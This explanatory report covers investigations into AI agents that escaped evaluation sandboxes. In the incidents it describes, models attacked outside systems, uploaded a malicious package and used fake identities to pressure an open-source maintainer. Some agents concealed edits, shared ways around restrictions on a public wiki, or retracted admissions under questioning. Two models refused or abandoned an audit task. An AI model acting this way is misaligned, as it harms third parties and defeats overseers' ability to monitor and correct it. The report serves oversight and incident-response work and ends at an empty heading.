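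Removing the chain of thought isn't a general solution, though. The monitor caught the internal research model largely because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, which was hard to see from its actions alone. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have someone examine the cases where the results differ. This would cost about twice as much, but it would show where the agent's reasoning had changed the monitor's verdict.

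Checking the network logs would have been simpler, because a connection from a supposedly sealed machine to a public address is a problem whatever the agent wrote about it. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed these logs more thoroughly.

The instructions also made review harder because they didn't say which systems the agent was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state this in every prompt, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, and it gives later reviewers a rule to judge the agent's actions by.

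### How the fourth incident came to light

The first search missed an incident from January because the AI agents Anthropic used to search its files overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had relied on agents so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. In August, staff found the overlooked transcripts while assembling records for an independent investigation by METR. They searched them and found that the early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's machine.

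The 141,006 runs had looked like a complete list of the runs at risk. Anthropic could not have found an incident in a transcript missing from that list, however well it read the others. A company should first check that its list is complete, as an auditor would, for instance by comparing it with the bills for the computers its evaluations used.

After this, Anthropic stopped trying to predict which runs might have had internet access and searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

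### What finding the known cases again can prove

The wider sweep recovered all four incidents, which is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that its recall was high. A sweep with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Even if the four were a random selection of all the incidents in the files, the result would show with 95% confidence only that recall was above about 47%.

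All four incidents involved long hacking exercises in environments from the same company, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so they were not a random sample either. The search might be excellent at finding incidents like these but poor at finding, say, an agent that quietly misused an employee's login during ordinary coding work.

Each stage could have missed cases. The first depended on text such as a public web address appearing in the transcript, so it could have missed anything an agent had scrambled, as agents did at Hugging Face. Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents, which makes this less worrying for similar cases but is little evidence about different ones. In the second stage, Claude judged transcripts that Claude had written, and the test of the offline monitor showed that a persuasive transcript can mislead such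 a reviewer. The second stage did recognise the Mythos 5 incident, perhaps because whether an agent reached a real system is a more factual question than whether it behaved acceptably.

Even if Anthropic checked a random sample of 30,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found them all clean, as many as 47,000 bad ones could remain. Anthropic would learn more by planting many kinds of synthetic incidents among the transcripts, including some unrelated to hacking, and counting how many passed each stage of the search.

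The finding of no other cases "of similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder ones. In a separate August review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several misconfigured environments whose weaknesses its models had used, though none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment. Such near misses are worth counting because an open connection that one agent uses harmlessly could let another attack somebody.

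### Rerunning the incidents

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude had regularly written that the internet was simulated, and the company took this to be what Claude believed. Anthropic withdrew its description of the incidents six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concludes that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

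Anthropic changed its mind partly because it could rerun the models, which METR couldn't do with the model behind most of the attacks on Hugging Face. Anthropic's researchers cut off each transcript shortly before a harmful action, changed some of the evidence, and let the model continue. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the results of the tool calls, so the model being tested couldn't harm anyone.

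| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the package registry was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted against it about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
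| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Went on to access the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Accessed the target in 23% of reruns, nearly always just to read from it |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped its attack, compared with 5.5% of reruns before |
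| Internal research model | Let it end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

These results suggest different remedies for different models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated the attack as permitted, so clearly stating what it could attack would probably have prevented most of the harm. The research model kept looking for targets partly because it had no way to give up. Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain, because strong hints changed what it wrote but not its actions.

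Mythos 5 also interpreted evidence differently once it had committed to a plan. The researchers showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model often didn't address the question. But in 72% of cases, the original model described the result as part of the simulation.

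Reminders of the task's limits quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

In July, Anthropic noted that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real, and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The reruns also weakened this suggestion. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A single transcript shows only one way a run could have gone, and the original run went unusually well.

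### Asking the model what it knew

The researchers also questioned the models at different points in the transcripts. When questioned just after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, that share was close to zero. An investigator who questioned the model only at the end would have concluded that it had never suspected this.

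The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers said that its operators would not read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Opus 4.7 retracted its claims more readily. It first said that it had permission in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had granted it, the model always admitted that it had none.

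Anthropic looked for further evidence in the models' internal activity. One tool, which translates that activity into ordinary language, produced descriptions of a real environment at 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

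To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers built new simulated exercises that had no permitted solution and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The ranking is more informative than the rates, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests.

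Anthropic did not find a single cause in its training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's account

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. With that access, METR could draw its own sample and test how much the sweeps had missed. METR had less access in its Hugging Face inquiry, for which OpenAI chose the dates and supplied all the data.

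The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. It did publish other work on Anthropic in the meantime, which readers could confuse with the investigation. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's own internal report. Preparing for the investigation has already led Anthropic to discover the January incident.

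Other outsiders can check the most serious case because Anthropic released the 1,022-page Mythos 5 transcript. The company did not name the malicious package, but someone identified it with the help of AI, and Hakan confirmed it from PyPI's public records. These list 19 downloads by the standard installation tool on July 18, which is broadly consistent with Anthropic's figure of 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once. PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes, according to the registry's log. Hakan notes that such records help only people who already have an idea of what to look for.

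### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI discovered a similar incident on July 28, while Anthropic was still preparing its first disclosure. The institute was testing seven models on simulated networks. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker might do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

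The agents had begun these actions on July 25, so they were detected within about three days, but it could easily have taken longer. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no monitor on the evaluation itself. If an agent had connected directly to the project's website, it might have looked like any other agent using its permitted internet access.

UK AISI had only 122 runs, so it could review all of them, using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The behaviour was so common in these runs that random sampling would have worked well. A random sample of ten transcripts would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action.

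In the worst run, Mythos 5 created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these instructions. An investigator who read only one of those later transcripts could have missed where the accounts came from.

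The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that Anthropic's incidents came from a problem in the supply of evaluations, not four separate model failures, because one company built all four environments. The shared environments do explain how Claude reached the internet. But the model's own behaviour must be part of the explanation too, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders from a different environment at UK AISI, where nobody had told it that it was offline.

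UK AISI then ran its own experiments with simulated tool calls, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

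In Anthropic's reruns, one plain statement about the public internet had been enough to stop Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had read, while UK AISI put its evidence in a summary of earlier work. In Anthropic's own tests, a reminder quickly lost its effect.

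Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models this way, and five of them also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. An investigator who asks a model about an incident afterwards may therefore get a sensible answer that is poor evidence of how the model behaves during a task. Rerunning the task is a better test, but the institute had to exclude OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated.

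UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, and has begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic could also use the institute's nine Mythos 5 transcripts to help measure the recall of its own sweep, by running both stages over all 43 of the institute's Mythos 5 runs and counting how many of the nine it finds. The institute found the nine by following up a network alert and reading every run, so Anthropic's search methods did not affect which cases were found.

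## Agent messages on a German wiki: what outsiders and AI investigators could reconstruct

Outsiders can't search agents' transcripts the way Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could search their own, but agents that reach the internet also leave traces on other people's websites. In late August 2026, four researchers found about 18,000 messages that agents had posted on public wikis, nearly all in May and June. About 17,000 were on DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. Many of the agents had names like "OpenAIResearcher", but OpenAI had not told the public anything about them.

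The researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their report and data on September 4. Von Arx heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale.

### Searching without an alert

After the Hugging Face attack, the four wanted to know whether other agents were active on the open internet. They had no suspicious event to trace, so they asked where an agent meant only to read the web might still leave a message. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they put this question to Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named the family of wiki software that DSEWiki uses.

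The messages showed what the agents were working on. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, they had to answer a series of questions about American statistics, with only seconds for each answer. Many agents received the same questions in the same order, so they posted the ones they had seen and asked others to add the ones that came next. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. One agent reported using such a method successfully 14 minutes after another had posted it.

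| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting on DSEWiki |
| June 2 | DSEWiki's moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| June 16 | A week begins in which agents make about 13,000 edits |
| June 19 | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| June 22 | The posting stops |
| June 26 | Visitors from 33 internet addresses linked to OpenAI open the wiki |
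| July 1–2 | Agents post a last burst of messages on a different topic |

The moderator sensibly guessed that a flood of links on a dormant site was spam, which gave him reason to delete the posts without asking who had sent them. If the early posts already carried OpenAI's name, a message to the company on June 2 could have warned it two weeks before the busiest period. But he would have had to know that a company might lose track of its agents this way, and few people outside the industry knew that.

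### What the deletions removed

The moderator deleted pages one at a time, usually in the evening. Business Today (2026) reports that over five days in June he removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The clean-up took tens of hours and continued for five weeks after the posting stopped, so he had probably finished about a month before the researchers arrived.

The four could still read most of what he had deleted, because they rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history. But noze notes that DSEWiki's history kept only edits of more than 64 characters, and another wiki's only those of more than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. A list of three or four American states is shorter than 64 characters, but it could be a complete and useful message on this task. Short messages are therefore probably underrepresented in the surviving record, and 18,000 is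 a minimum.

A site owner who finds something similar should save a copy of the pages and the server's visitor log before cleaning up, as OpenAI's responders did with the Artifactory server.

### Who ran the agents, and when OpenAI noticed

The four had several kinds of evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half of the agents' names suggested a link to the company. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEWiki came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It also reports that the researchers found related traffic from a service OpenAI uses to fetch web pages.

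None of this is conclusive. Anyone can type "OpenAI" into a name box, and OpenAI is only one of many companies that use Azure. The visits of June 26 were better evidence because browsing from another company's addresses is much harder than typing its name. The researchers still regarded the link to OpenAI as an educated guess, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

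The visits also suggest when OpenAI found out, though accounts differ on whether they came before or after the posting stopped. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says the posting stopped after the visits, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. In noze's timeline, the visits came four days after the posting stopped. If that order is right, the visits can't have led to the shutdown. Someone at OpenAI might have learned of the posts earlier by another route, or the job might have finished. Either would leave the same abrupt stop in the wiki's history.

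Somebody at OpenAI had very likely seen the wiki by June 26, 33 days after the first post there and 70 days before the public heard of it. The next day, responders to the port sweep found agents using Artifactory as a message board and let their evaluation continue. Knowing about the wiki would have made the Artifactory board look much less like a quirk of one hacking test. Nothing public shows whether the staff who saw the wiki and the responders knew of each other's findings.

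The July 1–2 burst came after the visits. If the agents behind it were also OpenAI's, the company had not yet closed the route they used.

### Following odd names to other sites

Once the data was published, other people could search for signs of the agents. Within hours, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent look for the strange names the agents used and the phrases they repeated. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Swarmchasers, an online group he belongs to, has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

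Reuters reviewed findings from six sets of investigators. Satter and Seetharaman describe three common methods in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Investigators matched identical strings of text posted on different sites around the same time, looked for the same or similar usernames, and searched for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some also traced posts to Azure addresses.

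A few of the traces were in places that nobody had meant as a message board. Vanderbilt University runs a link shortener with a public statistics page, which recorded agents requesting one address tens of thousands of times, together with the text of their queries to an FBI crime-statistics site. The FBI's database was public, so the agents had got around a limit on automated use and had not stolen private records. But *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the entries on the statistics page included somebody's access key, which an agent had found exposed online. An investigator has to remove such keys before publishing logs like these.

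Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and volunteers couldn't trace most of the new sites to any company. A matching phrase from May is good evidence of the same agents, but after September 4 anyone could have copied the phrases as a joke.

Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many sites nobody has found. If one searcher finds a sites, another finds b, and m sites are on both lists, the total is about

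a × b / m.

The share of the second list that the first searcher also found, m/b, estimates the share of all sites that the first searcher found. Nobody has published how far Yoon's list overlaps with Von Arx's. If the lists had 14 sites in common, the total would be about 30, and if they had only nine, it would be 46. Even these figures would probably be too low, because the formula assumes that the two searches were independent, but both groups were following the same swarm's habits. Agents that used ordinary names, or none, would be missing from both lists.

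### What a site owner can see

A site's owner can see more than an outside volunteer, because the server also records visitors who read pages without posting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems and published its findings on October 5, along with a list of the edits. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents attempted edits to Wikipedia that were never published, and tried unsuccessfully to reach other websites through a note-taking tool. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

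The foundation found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate. Volunteers could not easily have established that, since they could search only the pages visible to them. But the effort the investigation took concerned even the foundation, which has a security team, unlike most owners of twenty-year-old hobby sites.

OpenAI could have helped by telling site owners which pages and dates to check. On September 9, it did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five of the other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him. His servers would have been a good place to start, because he may hold the visitor logs for all six.

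### Questions that only OpenAI's records can answer

The public record is good evidence of what agents posted and when. It is much poorer evidence of why.

| Question | What public records show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Timed questions about American statistics | The agents' instructions, and whether this was training or testing |
| Why did so many agents choose DSEWiki? | Agents tried another wiki about two weeks earlier | The first agents' transcripts and the model's training history |
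| How many agents read the messages? | The number of names that posted, about 3,700 | All the transcripts from the same job |
| Did the shared answers help? | Agents' own reports of success | The agents' scores |
| Why did the posting stop? | An abrupt end on June 22 | OpenAI's records of when the job ended and who ended it |

Some published accounts go beyond this evidence. noze writes that no instruction mentioned other agents or collaboration. The instructions are not public, though the claim is very probably true, since OpenAI treats the episode as misbehaviour. Ars Technica describes the work as a probable test of hacking ability, which fits the posts about escaping restrictions but not the questions about employment and health.

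The choice of DSEWiki is harder to explain. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to go. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training would have strengthened whatever had led them there, and later agents would have tended to go there from the start. noze prefers to explain the choice as a focal point, the game theory term for an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Copies of one model would be especially likely to settle on the same obscure site. OpenAI could test the two ideas by giving the task to a copy of the model from before May 11. If that copy also went to DSEWiki, the later training would not be needed to explain the choice.

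Investigators should be particularly careful when inferring motives. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what agents did on its servers and still misjudged what many of them were trying to do. The wiki researchers had an advantage over Hugging Face because the agents they studied were writing to each other and often explained themselves. But the agents wrote those messages for other agents to read, and the chain of thought behind a message might show different reasons.

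The four wiki researchers could look wherever they liked and publish what they found, but they had no transcripts. METR had transcripts, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, and the wiki activity fell outside them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate to keep their access. People who work from public records don't need that access, so the two kinds of inquiry are a useful check on each other.

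### What OpenAI knew and what it disclosed

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told them that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

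OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. Willison calls the denial specific and quite narrow. It concerns the legal team, while the four sources said resistance also came from others, and it refers to "the incident", while they described an attempt to widen the inquiry. Both accounts could be accurate, but outsiders can't tell without seeing what the investigators asked for and what answer they got.

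"Weeks earlier" is also hard to reconcile with visits in June, unless the people who opened the wiki that month did not tell senior officials. Whoever first saw the Artifactory message board seems not to have told senior officials about it.

The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised a framework within weeks for reporting such behaviour. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that a footnote in the company's previous reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. That earlier footnote may have referred to the wiki,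 but agents were also reaching the internet through Artifactory in those months.

OpenAI reasonably says that the industry lacks a standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as either. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Even without a standard, though, a company can email the owner of a website whose pages its agents have filled.

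### Can AI models do this work?

The published wiki data also made it possible to test AI investigators. METR had struggled with errors by its AI analysts, but nobody had measured how much of a real investigation a model could reproduce by itself. In a benchmark called MessageBoardAuditBench, twelve models received the wiki records without the researchers' annotations and had to work out what had happened and why, without searching the web. Each model had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of up to 3,000 words, and made three attempts at each time limit.

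The benchmark's makers took 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the data. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, graded how well each report covered each remaining finding, on a scale from 0 to 1. To discount vague matches, the makers converted a grade of s to

max(2s − 1, 0),

so that a grade of 0.8 became 0.6 and anything up to 0.5 became zero. Coverage of the findings made up 70% of the final score. The other 30% depended on how well the report's opening summary conveyed the main story.

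Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. Because of the conversion, Opus 5 may have at least partly found well over half of what the researchers did, despite scoring 51.5%. It also got no credit for anything true that the researchers had missed, since their report was the answer key. Some of the credit belongs to an older model, Opus 4.8, which took over in five of the six longer runs when Opus 5 declined to continue partway through. Fable 5.1 refused the task altogether, much as commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face.

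More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% in 10 minutes, 38.8% in 30 minutes and 48.6% in two hours. But GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes, and averaged only 38.4%. Part of its trouble was choosing what to report. When the makers asked for a report of 5,000 words instead of limiting it to 3,000, its coverage rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's. The makers had set the 3,000-word limit by mistake, because the agent they asked to count the words in the human report stopped partway through.

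### Reluctance to name a laboratory

OpenAI's models often recognised that a swarm of agents had written the messages. But they were less likely than other models to conclude that the swarm came from inside an AI laboratory, or to notice signs that the laboratory had responded. The models may have been protecting OpenAI. To test this, the benchmark's makers altered the data to point to Anthropic, changing the company and model names and replacing the Azure addresses with Amazon cloud addresses.

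OpenAI's models still did much worse than the others on these findings. On average, they named the laboratory about as often as before. GPT-5.6 Sol named it somewhat more often when the data pointed to Anthropic, scoring 24% instead of 15%, but the makers found no statistically significant bias towards either company. The most likely explanation is a general reluctance to accuse anyone on uncertain evidence. The makers estimated the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%.

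That test might not fool a model that recognises its own writing style, because the altered messages were still written by OpenAI's agents. Having a different model paraphrase every message first would help rule this out.

The cause matters less to someone relying on the report. An investigator who reads only that a swarm of unknown origin used a wiki may never check whether the company's own agents were responsible. Investigators can ask the model for every plausible origin and the evidence for each. They can also use models from several developers, since some weaker models did raise the possibility of an internal deployment.

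### Evidence that nobody supplied

A reader of the benchmark objected that it tests reconstruction more than investigation. The models received a fixed set of records that somebody had already found, cleaned and judged relevant. Unlike METR, they did not have to notice what was missing and ask for it.

The objection also applies to the wiki case, because the benchmark begins after DSEWiki has been found, and finding it was probably the hardest step. AI models did help with that step. Kimi K3 suggested the right kind of website and Wiedermann-Möller's agent found further sites, but in both cases a person had thought of the question. A better test would withhold part of the evidence, such as the history of the deleted pages, and let the model request records. The makers could then score whether it noticed the gap and requested the right records.

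### Results on ordinary security logs

AuditBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests models on the logs that operating systems keep. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five leading models 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. They built 25 on their own machines and took the rest from a large public collection. The models had four tasks:

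- decide whether an alert is a real attack or a false alarm;
- find changes that would let an attacker keep access to a machine;
- find attempts to move from one machine to another;
- find sensitive data leaving the machine.

Several models did well at the last task. On the others, they often reported harmless activity as an attack. They seemed to react strongly to unusual names and high volumes of activity, although a routine backup can have both. When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually accurate. On several tasks, smaller models matched or beat larger ones.

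The format of the logs also affected how well the models did. Anand and colleagues converted the raw logs to a compact list of which program had acted on which object, which cut one log from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. Some models did better on every task with the compact version, which also costs less to process. But a prompt change that helped one model could worsen another's results, so a company should test its own combination of model, prompt and log format on cases with known answers.

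The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, because an attack was present in 36 of the 51 scenarios, while most of a security team's real alerts are harmless. Like MessageBoardAuditBench, AuditBench starts from a selected set of records, because it assumes an analyst already has an alert and knows roughly where to look.

These models erred in the opposite direction from METR's analysts, which tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The difference may be because an operating system's log contains no reasoning that could persuade a reader.

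## The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and how long logs must be kept

People and AI models can investigate only what somebody recorded and kept. In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that studied major cyberattacks for the US government, published the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which describes how much each victim could learn from its logs.

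The group got in with forged tokens. When someone signs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves the person's identity to other services, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw made Exchange Online also accept that key for business and government accounts, so the group could open almost any mailbox without a password.

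### The log that exposed the intrusion

The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On June 15 its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Staff had worked out from this log which programs normally opened the department's mail, so the rule could flag anything unusual.

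The staff investigated the alerts even though the activity might have been normal, the rule had raised false alarms before, and they rated the alerts as only moderate. They contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. By Monday, after working through a holiday weekend, they had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the department in all.

Microsoft sold access to this log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later simulated the theft and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But a licence alone would not have exposed the group. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find this difficult.

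### Victims that could not look back

The US Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft switched on the premium logging, but this captured only new activity. Microsoft couldn't supply the older entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. Its first reports dated the theft of Commerce's data to June 21, but records it supplied later showed the group had got in by June 6.

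The UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked the premium log. The centre spent two days gathering victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice wrongly suggested that the group had stolen tokens from them.

The intrusion's start date is also uncertain. Microsoft dates it to May 15, a month before the State Department noticed it. The Board heard that it may have started earlier, because Microsoft's date relied on logs that normally went back only 30 days. The first malicious activity in the May logs came days after the group set up its first known server for the attack, which gives Microsoft's date some support. Still, when the earliest trace of an intrusion is close to the start of the available logs, an investigator should conclude only that the intrusion had begun by the date of that trace.

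Investigators recovered some of the history from other evidence. The government obtained a copy of a server the group had rented, which revealed another compromised State Department account. Hugging Face similarly recovered many of the agents' actions from an outside machine. Microsoft also had an unusually clear sign to search for, because its own systems no longer used the stolen key after it was revoked, so any further attempt to sign a token with that key had to come from the intruder.

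### A theft that nobody could trace

When the Board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when Storm-0558 had stolen the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. One lead was an earlier intrusion by the same group, which got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account between April and August 2021. If the group took the key then, investigators in June 2023 needed logs 22 to 26 months old.

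According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a system that signed tokens crashed in April 2021, producing a file with a copy of its memory, including the key. Staff moved the file to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through the engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs showing the theft, but it called this the most probable route and listed the faults it had fixed.

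Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because Microsoft had left customers to assume that it knew how the theft happened and had fixed the weakness that allowed it.

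The crash explanation lasted as long as it did partly because nobody could check it. With detailed logs from 2021, Microsoft could have looked for the file and for signs that someone had copied it. But keeping logs longer might not have been enough, because the logs would also have needed to record who opened such files.

### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, the month after the discovery, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed records of email access, and more than 30 other kinds of log, at no extra cost. It also doubled their default retention period from 90 to 180 days. The director of CISA said the agency had been working with Microsoft on this for over a year, so the discussions began well before the intrusion.

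The Board recommended that every cloud provider similarly offer free logs of all access to customers' business data, kept for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as each key is in use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some valuable kinds of log. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had to keep logs for the 2016 key from 2016 until at least 2025.

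This is a better way to set a retention period than choosing one period for all logs, because a key can be misused for as long as it works. The same applies to a login that agents can use. If the login works for three years, the company should be able to review logs from all three.

In May 2024, Microsoft promised to keep all its security logs for at least two years and to make six months of appropriate logs available to customers (Bell, 2024, *Security above all else*). By September, it had a two-year retention period for its identity system's audit logs, long enough to cover the whole life of its current signing keys, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). Other logs took longer. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that, by November 2025, six of seven major categories of log met the minimum retention period and just over 72% of services fully followed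 the standard log format.

Customers still pay more for longer retention. Microsoft keeps the main audit records of premium customers for one year by default, and for up to ten years with an additional licence.

### The rules in December 2026

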